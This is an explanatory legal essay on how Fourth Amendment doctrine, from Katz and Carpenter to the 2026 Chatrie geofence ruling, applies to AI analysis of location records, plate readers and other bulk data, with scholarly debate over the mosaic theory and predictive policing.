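# The Fourth Amendment and AI-powered government surveillance

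## How courts decide what counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment forbids the government from conducting "unreasonable searches and seizures" of "persons, houses, papers, and effects". A judge may issue a warrant, which is advance permission to search, only if there is probable cause and the warrant describes what officers may search. The Amendment's framers were thinking of officers who entered houses and went through papers. Police now also use cameras, phone records and commercial databases, along with artificial intelligence that can go through all of them. Judges and scholars disagree about how far the Amendment limits that kind of surveillance.

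Most of the disagreement is over what counts as a "search". If an officer's act is not a search, the Amendment's search rules do not apply, and the officer needs no warrant or suspicion. If it is a search, it must be reasonable. In a criminal investigation, that usually means getting a warrant first, with exceptions for emergencies and a few other situations. A defendant who shows that officers searched illegally can ask the court to exclude what they found. The court may still admit it under the good-faith exception, which dates from *United States v. Leon* (1984) and covers evidence that officers gathered in reasonable reliance on a warrant that later proves invalid.

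### Katz and its early limits

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court's latest major ruling on what counts as a search, Justice Elena Kagan recounted how the definition has changed. At first, the Court mostly asked whether officers had physically intruded on private property. But in *Katz v. United States* (1967), it held that agents had conducted a search by recording a man's calls from a phone booth, because the Amendment "protects people, not places". Courts took their test from Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurring opinion. Under that test, officials conduct a search when they intrude on something a person seeks to keep private, if society accepts the expectation of privacy as reasonable.

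The test is vague because "reasonable" could describe what Americans do expect or what they should be able to expect. The Court has admitted that it has no single formula for deciding. In practice, the justices reason from earlier cases and from the Amendment's purposes, one of which is to hinder "a too permeating police surveillance", in the words of a 1948 opinion.

The Supreme Court soon narrowed *Katz*. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators obtained a man's cancelled cheques and deposit slips from his bank. The Court held that this was not a search because the man had given the information to the bank in the ordinary course of business and so took the risk that the bank would pass it on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials on a landline. Under the resulting rule, called the third-party doctrine, people generally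 lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business.

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a beeper, a simple radio transmitter, to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court held that a person driving on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in those movements, since anyone could watch the car go by. The defendant warned that this would permit round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen. The Court answered that "different constitutional principles" might apply if such surveillance ever occurred. A year later, in *United States v. Karo*, it held that using a beeper to learn what was inside a private home was a search.

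### Jones and Carpenter

The Court returned to the warning in *Knotts* almost thirty years later, in *United States v. Jones* (2012). Police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car, and the Court decided the case on the traditional ground that they had trespassed on the vehicle. But five justices, in separate opinions by Samuel Alito and Sonia Sotomayor, thought that the tracking itself invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy, even though it all took place in public. Before the digital age, Alito wrote, following someone for an extended period was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people could reasonably assume that nobody was cataloguing every trip they made. The underlying idea is that many acts of collection can together amount to a search even if none of them would alone. Scholars call this the mosaic theory.

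*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) turned that reasoning into a holding and made the first major exception to the third-party doctrine. Police investigating a series of Radio Shack robberies suspected Timothy Carpenter and, without a warrant, ordered his wireless carriers to hand over cell-site records, which showed the towers his phone had connected to. The records gave his location an average of 101 times a day, to within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles, and placed him near the robberies when they happened. One carrier turned over 127 days of records, but the order to another covered only seven days, and the Court held that obtaining seven days of records was a search. It expressly left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be one.

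The Court reasoned that a phone follows its owner into private places such as homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Location records exist for everyone, not just suspects, so police can pick a person later and reconstruct their past movements at "the click of a button". The Court did not extend the third-party doctrine to these records because it thought they revealed far more than dialled numbers or bank slips. It also did not accept that people "share" them in any ordinary sense, since modern life more or less requires a phone and a phone produces the records automatically. *Miller* and *Smith* remained good law for the records they covered. Despite the ruling, Carpenter later lost on good-faith grounds, according to Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*.

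### The robbery and the geofence

At about 4:50 p.m. on 20 May 2019, a man walked into a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and handed the teller a note demanding $100,000. He drew a gun, made the manager open a safe and left on foot with $195,000. From witnesses and camera footage, police learned only that he had come from the corner of a church next door, apparently talking on a phone.

In June the officers obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were in a given area at a given time. Google had received its first such warrant in 2016, and by 2020 it was receiving more than 11,000 a year. It could answer them using Location History, a feature that more than 500 million users had turned on. Location History logged a phone's position about every two minutes. It combined GPS with signals from Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth beacons and cell towers to locate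 the phone to within about 20 metres, and it could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on.

The officers drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union, which took in the church as well. The search then went through three steps that Google had worked out with law enforcement:

1. Google gave police location data, without names, for every phone inside the circle from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it. There were 19.
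2. Officers cut the list to nine. For those, Google supplied two hours of movements, inside and outside the circle, still without names.
3. Officers cut the list to three, and Google gave them the names and contact details.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight afterwards. A federal grand jury charged him, and he asked the trial court to exclude the Google data. The judge thought the warrant plainly violated the Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on it in good faith. Chatrie then entered a conditional guilty plea and received a 141-month sentence, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2025).

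On appeal, a panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, ruled that police had not conducted a search. The full Fourth Circuit (2025) reheard the case and affirmed the result in a single sentence. Its judges had split seven to seven on whether there was a search. Chief Judge Albert Diaz declined to take a side, citing "judicial modesty", and based his vote on good faith alone. EDRM's *En Banc Fourth Circuit Geofence Decision is Splintered* quotes his point that no court had yet ruled on whether such warrants were legal when the detective applied for this one.

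### Why two hours was enough

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that the officers had conducted a search. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined Kagan's opinion. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for his own reasons. Justices Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett dissented, but Thomas joined only the part of Alito's opinion arguing that the Court should not have ruled on the question, so only Alito and Barrett took the view that there had been no search.

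Kagan saw the case as similar to *Carpenter*, but with better data. Location History was far more precise than the cell-site records in *Carpenter*, and it recorded a phone's location about 720 times a day, compared with 101. Like those records, it let police look into the past, and it let them start with a place instead of a person. She also saw the data as more the user's own, because hardly anyone knows that cell-site records exist, while people used Location History as a kind of journal, to look up a restaurant or the sights they had seen on holiday.

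The government mainly argued that two hours of movements show little about a person's life, so police should be free to look at short stretches without any Fourth Amendment limit. Kagan answered that one trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer can be as private as anything a person does, and that officers can aim a geofence at exactly such places, or at a gun show or a political rally. She also rejected the idea that the Amendment applies only once an intrusion has gone far enough. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees nothing but a rug has still searched the house, and the recordings in *Katz* lasted 18 minutes.

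Her broadest argument was that limiting officers to a two-hour extract protects nobody when they can choose those hours, with hindsight, from a complete record. She worried that the government could reach all of a phone user's movements, so that it "possesses a virtual panopticon with which to scrutinize its citizens' activities". (The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which unseen guards could watch every cell.) A time limit would also be awkward to apply. If officers could get six hours of data without a warrant, it would be unclear whether one could request the morning's data, wait half an hour, and request the afternoon's.

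Kagan distinguished *Knotts*, in which the Court held that police had not conducted a search when they followed a car for hours, on two grounds. The 1983 ruling was limited to a rudimentary device and left open the question of more powerful tools. It also concerned travel on public roads, whereas a phone can be tracked inside buildings too. The government conceded at oral argument that tracking a person into a private home, even for two hours, would "probably" be a search, but it pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that officers cannot know beforehand what they will find, so whether an act is a search cannot depend on what it turns up. The government's concession seems to leave little of the argument that the tracking was too brief to be a search. Even Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor who supported the government in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*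 (2026), had urged the Court not to rest its answer on the short period involved.

Kerr, like the government in its second argument, relied instead on the user's choice. Location History is optional, and only about a third of Google's account holders had switched it on. On this view, Chatrie volunteered his movements, as the depositor in *Miller* volunteered his bank slips. Kagan responded that Google had prompted people repeatedly and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without Location History. Google also did not tell them in the prompt how often or how exactly it would record them. More generally, she argued that almost everything on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in, including email, photo storage and calendars, and all of it would lose protection if opting in were enough to forfeit it. She concluded that people do not give up their rights by doing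 the ordinary things phone users do.

### Gorsuch's property theory

Gorsuch would have dropped *Katz*. He finds no basis for it in the Amendment's text and thinks judges can apply it only by consulting their own intuitions. He asked why tracking Chatrie digitally for an hour or two invades his privacy when an officer could have tailed him for just as long. Kagan answers by pointing to the database and the indoor locations, but the question is a fair one for anyone who relies on *Katz*.

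He began with the words "papers" and "effects", and argued that "effects" in the founding era meant almost any kind of personal property. He reasoned that Location History qualified because Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete it, Google called it Chatrie's information and promised to guard it, and Virginia law classes computer data as property. Chatrie still owned the data after storing it with Google, just as a driver who hands the keys to a valet still owns the car. Harper (2026), in *Judicial Conservatives Mostly AWOL in Chatrie*, identifies such an arrangement as a bailment and regrets that no other justice took up the theory.

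Gorsuch reasoned that police searched these effects when they made Google look through them, and again when they examined the results and asked for more. His theory offers a stronger basis for protection than *Katz* when a user really controls a record. It would presumably offer less protection for records that a company makes about people for its own purposes and that those people cannot see or delete.

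Alito criticized the property-based argument on other grounds. Police never received Chatrie's files, he wrote, only a spreadsheet of facts Google had drawn from them, and nobody owns the fact that he was at a certain place at a certain time. He argued that if Chatrie had written a private memoir of his crimes, police could still have asked the proofreader whether Chatrie was at the credit union. Kagan kept to *Katz*, which the Court had applied for some 60 years. She noted that property law often shapes what people reasonably regard as private, so the two approaches will sometimes lead to the same result.

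### Alito's objections

Alito thought that the Court should not have decided the case. He called the opinion advisory, since Chatrie would almost certainly lose on good faith whatever the justices decided about searches. He also considered the question obsolete, because in July 2025 Google had moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices and said that it could no longer answer this kind of warrant. Kagan replied that the Fourth Circuit could reconsider good faith, and that *Leon* allows courts to settle the Fourth Amendment question first to guide police. The obsolescence objection seems weaker, since other apps still collect location. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep the information.

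Alito argued that an order to produce documents did not count as a search during the first century of the Republic, and that under *Miller* Chatrie had accepted the risk of sharing his data with Google, which used it to sell advertising. The majority answered that *Carpenter* had already considered and rejected these points. Alito also argued that *Carpenter* supported his view, because it concerned a week or more of records covering everywhere a person went, which no phone user could avoid creating, while Chatrie's case concerned two hours around a public business and a feature that most people did without. Kagan disputed that the search was confined to a public place. The data that police obtained for the nine phones extended well beyond the circle and showed people travelling to homes, a school and a hospital.

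His best argument was about the limits of the new rule. Card payments are nearly as hard to avoid as phones, and a bank statement can show which church a person gives to and which clinic they visit, yet under *Miller* police may obtain it without a warrant. Kagan's two tests, how revealing the records are and whether people truly share them, do not clearly separate location data from Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, and she did not try to apply the tests to those records. Just Security, which broadly welcomes the decision, concedes that the Court has never fully explained the difference.

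Readers of the opinion disagree about how much it changes. Alito predicted "seismic waves", while Just Security calls the ruling narrow and incremental. Kerr, in Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, finds it surprising and expansive, and suggests that people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes. Just Security is right about the holding, which covers only phone location. But the passage about the ordinary things phone users do is not limited to location, and defence lawyers will quote it in cases about other data.

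### What the Court left open

The justices did not decide whether the warrant was valid. Chatrie argues that no geofence warrant can be, because Google has to look through all its users' records to find the few phones inside the circle, much as if police opened every safe deposit box in a bank because they suspected one held contraband. If courts accept that argument, other searches of large databases would probably be invalid too, such as a demand for every phone that connected to a certain tower or every person who searched for a certain poison. The Fifth Circuit already considers all geofence warrants unconstitutional. In his brief, Kerr defended the initial request for phones inside the circle as limited enough in time and space, but said it was unclear whether the wider two-hour request was legal.

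Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have gone further than Kagan and condemned the requests for wider movements and for names. Officers had promised only to "attempt" to narrow the list, without stating criteria or returning to the magistrate. They first asked for the fuller data on all 19 phones and cut the number only because Google insisted, so Google, rather than a judge, protected the other people in the circle.

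The ruling immediately affected two other geofence cases. On 30 June the Court set aside decisions from Texas's highest criminal court and the Eleventh Circuit and sent them back for reconsideration, Mealey's reported in *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026). The Court did not address whether agencies may buy such data. Chatrie's own case went back to the Fourth Circuit, where a former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have asked the court to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. By 20 October the court had scheduled argument, Mealey's reported in *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). The title of an early December post in Reason, *The Fourth Circuit Returns to Chatrie* (2026), indicates that the warrant was still the focus there. The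 good-faith exception also remains open, and the UNC School of Government expects that it will almost certainly defeat Chatrie, as it defeated Carpenter.

In all of these cases, police acquired a recording, a log or a list of phones. Alito's remark in *Jones* about difficulty and cost applies equally to the later work of following people through footage, sorting records and connecting files. That work once took many officers. With AI, very few officers can now do much of it, including on material that police obtained without a search.

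## Whether analysing data can be a search in itself

Suppose a plate reader, a camera that logs passing licence plates with the time and place, records a woman's car near a medical building one Tuesday morning. A government agency has bought phone location records from a data broker, a company that gathers and sells personal data, and they show that her phone was in the building for three hours. She has also thanked her colleagues on a public social media account for covering her Tuesdays. None of these facts alone shows that she is ill. An officer gives all three to an AI system and asks what is happening in her life, and the system answers that she is probably having chemotherapy. If the car had been near a mosque on a Friday, the system might have inferred her religion instead.

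Some judges and scholars hold that whether officials conducted a search depends only on how they obtained each piece of information, not on what later analysis reveals. On this acquisition view, reading the plate was not a search, because anyone could have seen the car, and neither was reading the post. The phone location is a harder case because the Court has not ruled on purchases, although under *Chatrie* police would have conducted a search if they had demanded the data from a technology company. Whether or not the purchase was a search, the acquisition view holds that the officer's later questions about the data were not, and that they could not turn the purchase into one.

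A judge who accepts the mosaic theory could find a search, because the three facts together reveal something that no stranger was likely to work out. The judge would have more trouble deciding whether the search happened when the agency held all three facts, when the officer asked the question or when the answer appeared. Gorsuch's property theory would probably not help the woman, since the police made the plate record, she published the post herself, and she cannot see or delete the broker's entry.

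### The argument from Maynard

The word "mosaic" came from national-security cases in which the government argued that it should be able to withhold harmless-looking documents because a foreign intelligence service could piece them together. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington used that reasoning against the government in a case where police had tracked Antoine Jones's Jeep by GPS for four weeks. His case later reached the Supreme Court as *Jones*.

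Judge Douglas Ginsburg gave two reasons for calling the tracking a search. Strangers could have seen any one of Jones's trips, but the chance that a single stranger would see a whole month of them was practically zero, so Jones had not exposed his movements over the month to the public. Those movements, taken together, also revealed things that no single trip could, such as what he did repeatedly and what he never did. Ginsburg's example was a woman who visits a gynaecologist and, some weeks later, a shop for baby supplies.

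The argument fits *Katz* well. If the test is what people reasonably expect to keep private, they surely have such expectations about the whole of their lives as well as about single facts. Officers would need a warrant to read a hospital letter in the woman's desk, so it seems odd that they should need nothing to infer the same diagnosis from scraps of data.

The Supreme Court has come close to deciding whether analysing data can itself be a search, but has not done so. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), officers measured the heat coming off a house and inferred that someone was growing marijuana inside. The Court rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search", and it repeated the phrase in *Carpenter*. But Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a footnote to *Kyllo* that the case was about the measurement, not the inference. Officials therefore cannot defend a search by arguing that they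 still had to draw a conclusion from it, but neither ruling makes drawing that conclusion a search.

### What combined data reveals

In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people. The records showed each phone's rough position, by the hour and the nearest antenna. Four randomly chosen points were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in the data. The traces had no names attached, but anyone who knows four places where a person has been could find that person's trace and read the rest of it. This finding undercuts the government's argument in *Chatrie* that the early data was harmless because Google had removed the names. Kerr also rejected that argument, because officers can easily link an account's records to a name.

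In *When Enough Is Enough*, Bellovin and colleagues (2014) tried to use such findings to answer Scalia's complaint in *Jones* that nobody had explained why four weeks of tracking was too long. They collected machine-learning results showing that predictions sometimes improve in jumps as more data is collected. In one study, software became much better at identifying a person's partner after five days of phone data, and at guessing ethnicity after five weeks. They proposed that courts set the legal line where predictions pass a chosen level of accuracy. This would be difficult because, as their own examples show, the line would fall in a different place for each type of information predicted.

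Those studies needed orderly records, but language models can work from ordinary writing. Staab and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave models the comments of real Reddit users and asked for personal details such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85 per cent of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a system to identify pseudonymous writers. It extracted identifying details from their writing, searched for candidates with similar profiles and then had a model reason about which candidate was the same person. They tested it by linking accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles and matching separate pieces of Reddit users' histories. At its best, the system found 68 per cent of the true matches, with nine in ten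 of its proposed matches correct, while the best older method found almost none.

The researchers could check the LinkedIn matches only because the users had linked their accounts themselves, and such people may be easier to find than those who try to hide. Even so, the results support Ginsburg's factual claim and indicate that weeks of tracking are largely unnecessary. They also show a steady rate of error. If the woman in the example was visiting her mother, the officer would have a plausible but wrong diagnosis on file.

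### Kerr's case against counting

In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), Kerr accepted that collections can reveal more than their parts. His objection was that courts could not build a workable rule on that fact, because they would have to settle four matters first:

- **The standard.** Judges could measure a mosaic by how much it reveals, as Ginsburg did, or by whether police of an earlier age could have gathered it, as Alito did in *Jones*.
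- **Grouping.** Somebody has to decide whether ten days of GPS tracking and ten days of camera footage add up to twenty, and whether two agencies' efforts count together.
- **Reasonableness.** If a mosaic needs a warrant, officers must apply before they know whether their surveillance will grow into one.
- **The remedy.** If the line falls on the twentieth day, a court might exclude everything the police learned or only what they learned after that day.

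AI makes the grouping problem worse. In the example, a county camera, a commercial broker and the woman herself each produced one of the facts, and nobody gathered them with her in mind.

In *The Digital Fourth Amendment* (2025), Kerr added evidence from courts that had tried to apply the theory. He told the justices in his *Chatrie* brief that fifteen years of experience had shown that nobody can administer it coherently. Appeals judges look back over the evidence and say whether something like a search seems to have happened. He traces this to a deeper flaw, quoting his book: "The invasiveness of new facts always depends on what else we know." An officer who has read a driver's posts can learn a great deal from a plate reading that would mean nothing to an officer who knows nothing about her. The release of a better model can also make the same reading more revealing, although the police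 have collected nothing new. Bellovin and colleagues wanted courts to allow for foreseeable improvements in software, but that would require officers to predict them.

Kerr's alternative starts from the physical searches the framers knew. He defines a search as an intrusion into a person, house, paper or effect, or the modern technological equivalent of one. An officer who breaks into a house to read the local newspaper on the kitchen table has conducted a search, even though the newspaper is on sale everywhere. By the same reasoning, an officer who thinks hard about lawfully obtained facts has not conducted one, however much those facts reveal. Kerr would let courts tighten a rule when technology greatly expands the government's power, which he calls equilibrium adjustment. But he argues that the tighter rule should cover a kind of record from the first item, so that nobody has to count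 how many items make a search.

This has the advantage that an officer can know before acting whether a warrant is necessary. It also fits Kagan's point in *Chatrie* that an act is either a search or not when it starts, regardless of what it turns up. A mosaic test that depends on what the AI system inferred would violate that principle.

### Replies from the theory's defenders

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, calls Kerr's chapter on the mosaic theory sound and skilfully argued, but thinks Kerr has the priorities backwards. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, Tokson's review of Kerr's book, compares forty seconds of government video of the area around a home with forty years of it. Nearly everyone would say that the second invades privacy and the first hardly does. Tokson thinks a definition of "search" that treats the two alike achieves clarity by sacrificing what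 the Amendment protects.

Tokson also doubts that Kerr's method is any more certain. Judges may apply an old rule by analogy or adjust it because technology has transformed the setting, and Kerr leaves that choice largely to intuition. Kerr thinks *Carpenter* was wrongly decided, and he would extend it only to new kinds of data that people cannot avoid disclosing and that reveal private matters of little legitimate interest to the state. On Tokson's reading, the only records in the book that pass this test are logs of the websites a person visits.

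Tokson also objects to how Kerr sorts records into protected and unprotected kinds. Kerr would not protect login IP addresses, the numbers that identify a device when it goes online, because they resemble phone numbers. But a phone's IP address can change as the phone moves between networks, so a series of addresses may show where its owner went. Analysis can therefore turn an unprotected kind of record into a protected one, and a rule that applies only to acquisition will not cover that change.

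In *The Right to Quantitative Privacy* (2013), David Gray and Danielle Citron proposed that courts avoid the counting problem by looking at the technology instead of the individual investigation. If a tool makes broad and indiscriminate surveillance possible, using it would be a search, however briefly it is used. This answers most of Kerr's questions about duration, but courts would then have to decide which tools qualify. That is difficult with a general-purpose AI model, which can be used to summarize one witness statement or to profile a city.

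### When only software looks

In the example, an officer chose the woman and read the answer. Software can also scan everyone's records and show officers only the matches. Kerr (2026), in *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, considers measuring such a scan by the size of the database, the filter that officials set, or the output. He chooses mainly the filter, and asks what the result exposes to human observation, expressly or by implication. Even an empty result can expose something by implication. If officers ask whether a named man visited a certain clinic and the software finds nothing, they learn that he did not.

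The choice makes a large difference in *Chatrie*. Google's first answer covered 19 phones out of more than 500 million accounts. If a search is measured by the size of the database, police searched all 500 million accounts, and no judge could find probable cause for that. Kerr instead measures a search by what police learn. They learned where 19 phones had been, and almost nothing about everyone else, only that their phones were outside a 150-metre circle for an hour. Kerr compares those other accounts to luggage that a drug dog sniffs without reacting. He adds that a company's decision to keep its records in one large database is a matter of network design and should not determine what police may do.

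Chatrie's lawyers argued that this was a general warrant, the kind of open-ended permission to search that the Amendment was written to forbid. The Fifth Circuit had accepted that argument in *United States v. Smith* (2024), partly because geofence warrants never name a user. Kerr responds to the lack of names by citing *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), in which the Supreme Court allowed a warrant to search a student newspaper for photographs that would identify unknown protesters. Gorsuch's opinion is harder for Kerr to accommodate, because Gorsuch counts Google's own pass through the data as a search. Gorsuch wrote only about Chatrie, but Google went through the other users' data in the same way, so his reasoning seems to apply to them too.

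Kerr had hoped that the Supreme Court would resolve the split over scans. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Final Version, "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"* (2026), he suggested that doing so was one of the easier ways to decide *Chatrie*. The Court left the matter to the Fourth Circuit.

His measure works best with a precise filter. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a September 2025 warrant in a child exploitation case. The suspect had told an undercover investigator that he once asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Prosecutors used that prompt to have OpenAI identify him. Anyone whose conversations did not match lost very little.

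"A digital filter is dumb", Kerr writes, and he compares it to a key that either fits a lock or does not. The comparison suits a search for a phrase or a set of coordinates, but not a language model that officials ask to find people who seem radicalized or mentally unstable. Such a model must judge every person in the database, and officials could later ask to see its judgements of the people it did not flag. The filter is also vague, so a judge could hardly say in advance what a match would mean. Kerr's focus on filters could account for this vagueness, since a vague request exposes more than a precise one, but the comparison with a key no longer supports his argument.

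A match can also lead to a closer search of an innocent person. *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes a hypothetical algorithm that flags a man who has bought fertilizer and a truck and emailed a Lebanese address. An agent then pulls his bank records, purchases and contacts, and finds that he was asking his uncle about expanding the farm. Judging each filter separately would also let officials build the profile that the mosaic theory was meant to prevent, by running a narrow scan for each clinic, then each church and each union hall.

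Friedman and Citron (2024) argue that indiscriminate bulk collection should have its own rules, which would require transparency, clear proof that it works, safeguards against harm and judicial review. Geofencing might not have met the requirement for proof. A former Google official who helped create the company's geofence policy told Kerr that the warrants were little more than "investigative lottery tickets" and that police abandoned many of them before learning any names.

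### Searching what the government already holds

Courts have dealt most directly with the analysis of data already collected in the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident whom agents arrested in 2011 as he tried to fly abroad to join a terrorist group. Some of the evidence was collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, attributes the programme's reach to American infrastructure, which almost everyone's online data is likely to pass through.

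In 2019 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld this incidental collection but treated a later query of the stored messages as a separate event that must itself be reasonable. The judges reasoned that the government may not always search what it lawfully holds. Police can seize a phone during an arrest, for example, but need a warrant to search it. The judges sent the case back to the district court, where Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall held, in a ruling made public in January 2025, that the queries about Hasbajrami had required a warrant. She still admitted the evidence on good-faith grounds.

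These rulings are the best authority for saying that a search can happen after collection ends. They would not clearly help the woman in the example, because her plate and her post were public from the start, whereas Hasbajrami's messages were private and the government had obtained them under a special power.

The rulings also assume that an official enters a query about a particular person. A language model summarizing a large store of messages could name an American without anyone entering that name, and rules written for queries might never apply. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that using language models in this work erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties.

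### Chatrie and the mosaic theory

Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the decision "may spell the practical end" of the mosaic theory. If two hours of location data is enough for a search, courts no longer need to ask whether two days is too much. Alito also thought the majority had given up the distinction between brief and extended tracking. Kerr had wanted the distinction dropped, but he opposed the result the Court reached by dropping it.

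Yet Kagan's reasoning owes a good deal to *Maynard*, which was concerned with the total amount of data police collected. Kagan applied that concern to the total they could access, by considering the complete record from which they took two hours of data. Gray and Citron proposed a similar approach in 2013, and it means judges don't have to measure how much data police collected.

It is less clear how this applies when no single company holds the complete record. Alito noted that firms have reasons to combine a customer's location, payments and purchases, which will make it harder to give each kind of record its own rule. An agency that combines licence plate readings, purchased location data and public posts builds a similar record. Kagan's worry about a panopticon would extend to that record, but her holding does not, because she distinguished *Knotts* partly by noting that people carry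 phones indoors. Stevens & Lee is therefore probably right about phone location. When officials gather facts in public, a single observation is still not a search, and a judge who wants to limit how much they gather will have to consider the observations together and answer Kerr's four questions.

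## AI analysis of cameras, plate readers and public life

Police may briefly stop a person without a warrant if they can point to specific facts that make it reasonable to suspect a crime. The Supreme Court set this "reasonable suspicion" standard in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), where a detective's suspicion came from watching two men take turns looking into the same shop window about a dozen times. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, argued in *The Rise of Big Data Policing* (2017) that databases weaken the standard even though its wording stays the same. An officer who can look up a stranger's arrests, associates and usual streets may have enough facts for a stop before the stranger does anything unusual.

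Ferguson described software used to select places to watch as well as people. Some police departments used forecasts of which 500-by-500-foot areas were likely to have burglaries or car thefts, and sent patrols there. He worried that officers in those areas would read ordinary behaviour as suspicious, and that judges would accept the forecast as one of the facts supporting a stop.

Chicago's police created a Strategic Subject List, or "heat list", which began with about 400 people whom an algorithm rated as most likely to be involved in a shooting, as gunman or victim. Officers visited some of them at home to offer help and to warn of harsh treatment if they offended. The department later scored almost 400,000 people. Researchers at the RAND Corporation evaluated the first version in 2016 and found that people on the list were no more or less likely than similar people to become victims of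 a shooting. But police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting, perhaps because detectives were using the list to find suspects. The department dropped the programme in November 2019. Two months later the city's inspector general criticized the scores as unreliable, partly because they counted arrests that had never led to a conviction.

Ferguson's argument about race starts from the same weakness in arrest data. Arrests show where police have been as well as where crimes have happened, so people in heavily patrolled Black neighbourhoods get higher scores, which bring more police attention and more arrests. Errors can also spread, because an officer in the street can't easily check an entry that another agency made. Courts offer limited help with such errors. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use evidence from an arrest on a warrant that a neighbouring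 county's database wrongly listed as active. Ferguson still wanted police to use data, but thought they could use much of it to send social services instead of patrols.

Police now use plate-reader data to identify drivers as suspicious. In The Record's *'Your Data Will Be Used Against You'*, Ferguson says that police run patterns of movement through algorithms that look for "suspicious" ones, then stop the car on a pretext such as speeding. Reason's *Flock* page summarizes the case of Alek Schott, an innocent Texas driver whose travel pattern an AI system flagged as abnormal. Officers invented reasons to pull him over and faked a drug dog's alert to justify searching the car. His lawsuit got the programme struck down in September 2026. Most drivers would find such a stop harder to challenge, since *Whren v. United States* (1996) allows a stop for any real traffic violation, whatever the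 officer's motive. Police then never have to show that the software's flag meets the *Terry* standard.

### Power instead of privacy

Ferguson's later book, *Your Data Will Be Used Against You* (2026), also covers the records people create about themselves with phones, cars, watches and pacemakers. In its introduction, published as *You Are a Warrant Away from Incrimination*, Ferguson (2026) imagines two students who cross a state line for an abortion. Investigators could reconstruct the trip from a Google search, the car's navigation system, two phones, toll records and plate readers.

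Ferguson also has less faith in warrants than many who want courts to require them. Probable cause is a low standard, police choose what the judge sees, and some magistrates are not lawyers. If a state makes abortion a crime, police can easily get a warrant for the students' records. He therefore considers warrants "keys to access information, rather than barriers". On this view, a victory like the one in *Chatrie* protects people mainly against officers who have no case.

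His alternative is the "tyrant test", which he set out in the *Georgetown Law Journal* in 2021. Lawmakers should assume that officials will abuse a new surveillance power and design checks to prevent it, including enforceable individual rights and real authority for local communities. If a technology fails the test, nobody should sell or use it. New Hampshire's plate-reader law would probably do better than most, because police there must delete a reading within three minutes unless the plate matches a wanted list, which leaves very little data for a future tyrant to abuse.

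Tokson's *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* makes the related argument that AI removes a check on whoever is in charge. Governments have always needed many people to watch a population and enforce orders, and some of those people refuse, leak information or stall. AI lets governments do this work with fewer people. Tokson thinks courts should take this into account when they apply the Fourth Amendment, which grew out of resistance to British officials' open-ended searches.

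The focus on power explains better than individual privacy does why plate readers worry people, since a single reading reveals almost nothing. But it is harder to turn into a ruling, because a judge usually considers one defendant and one query, and because ordinary police tools such as patrol cars would also be useful to a tyrant. Ferguson suggests that courts ask a narrower question, whether a technology lets police "rummage" through people's lives, and he thinks cameras that read every plate do. But a camera that looks only for stolen cars also has to read every plate, so courts would have to distinguish between reading a plate and keeping the record.

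### How a passing car becomes a history

Flock Safety, the largest supplier, has more than 120,000 cameras across the United States, according to the R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026). Its system works roughly as follows:

1. A roadside camera photographs each passing vehicle. Software reads the plate and notes the make and other features, which Ludwig (2026) says can include dents, roof racks and bumper stickers.
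2. The camera sends the photograph to an online database with the date, time and place.
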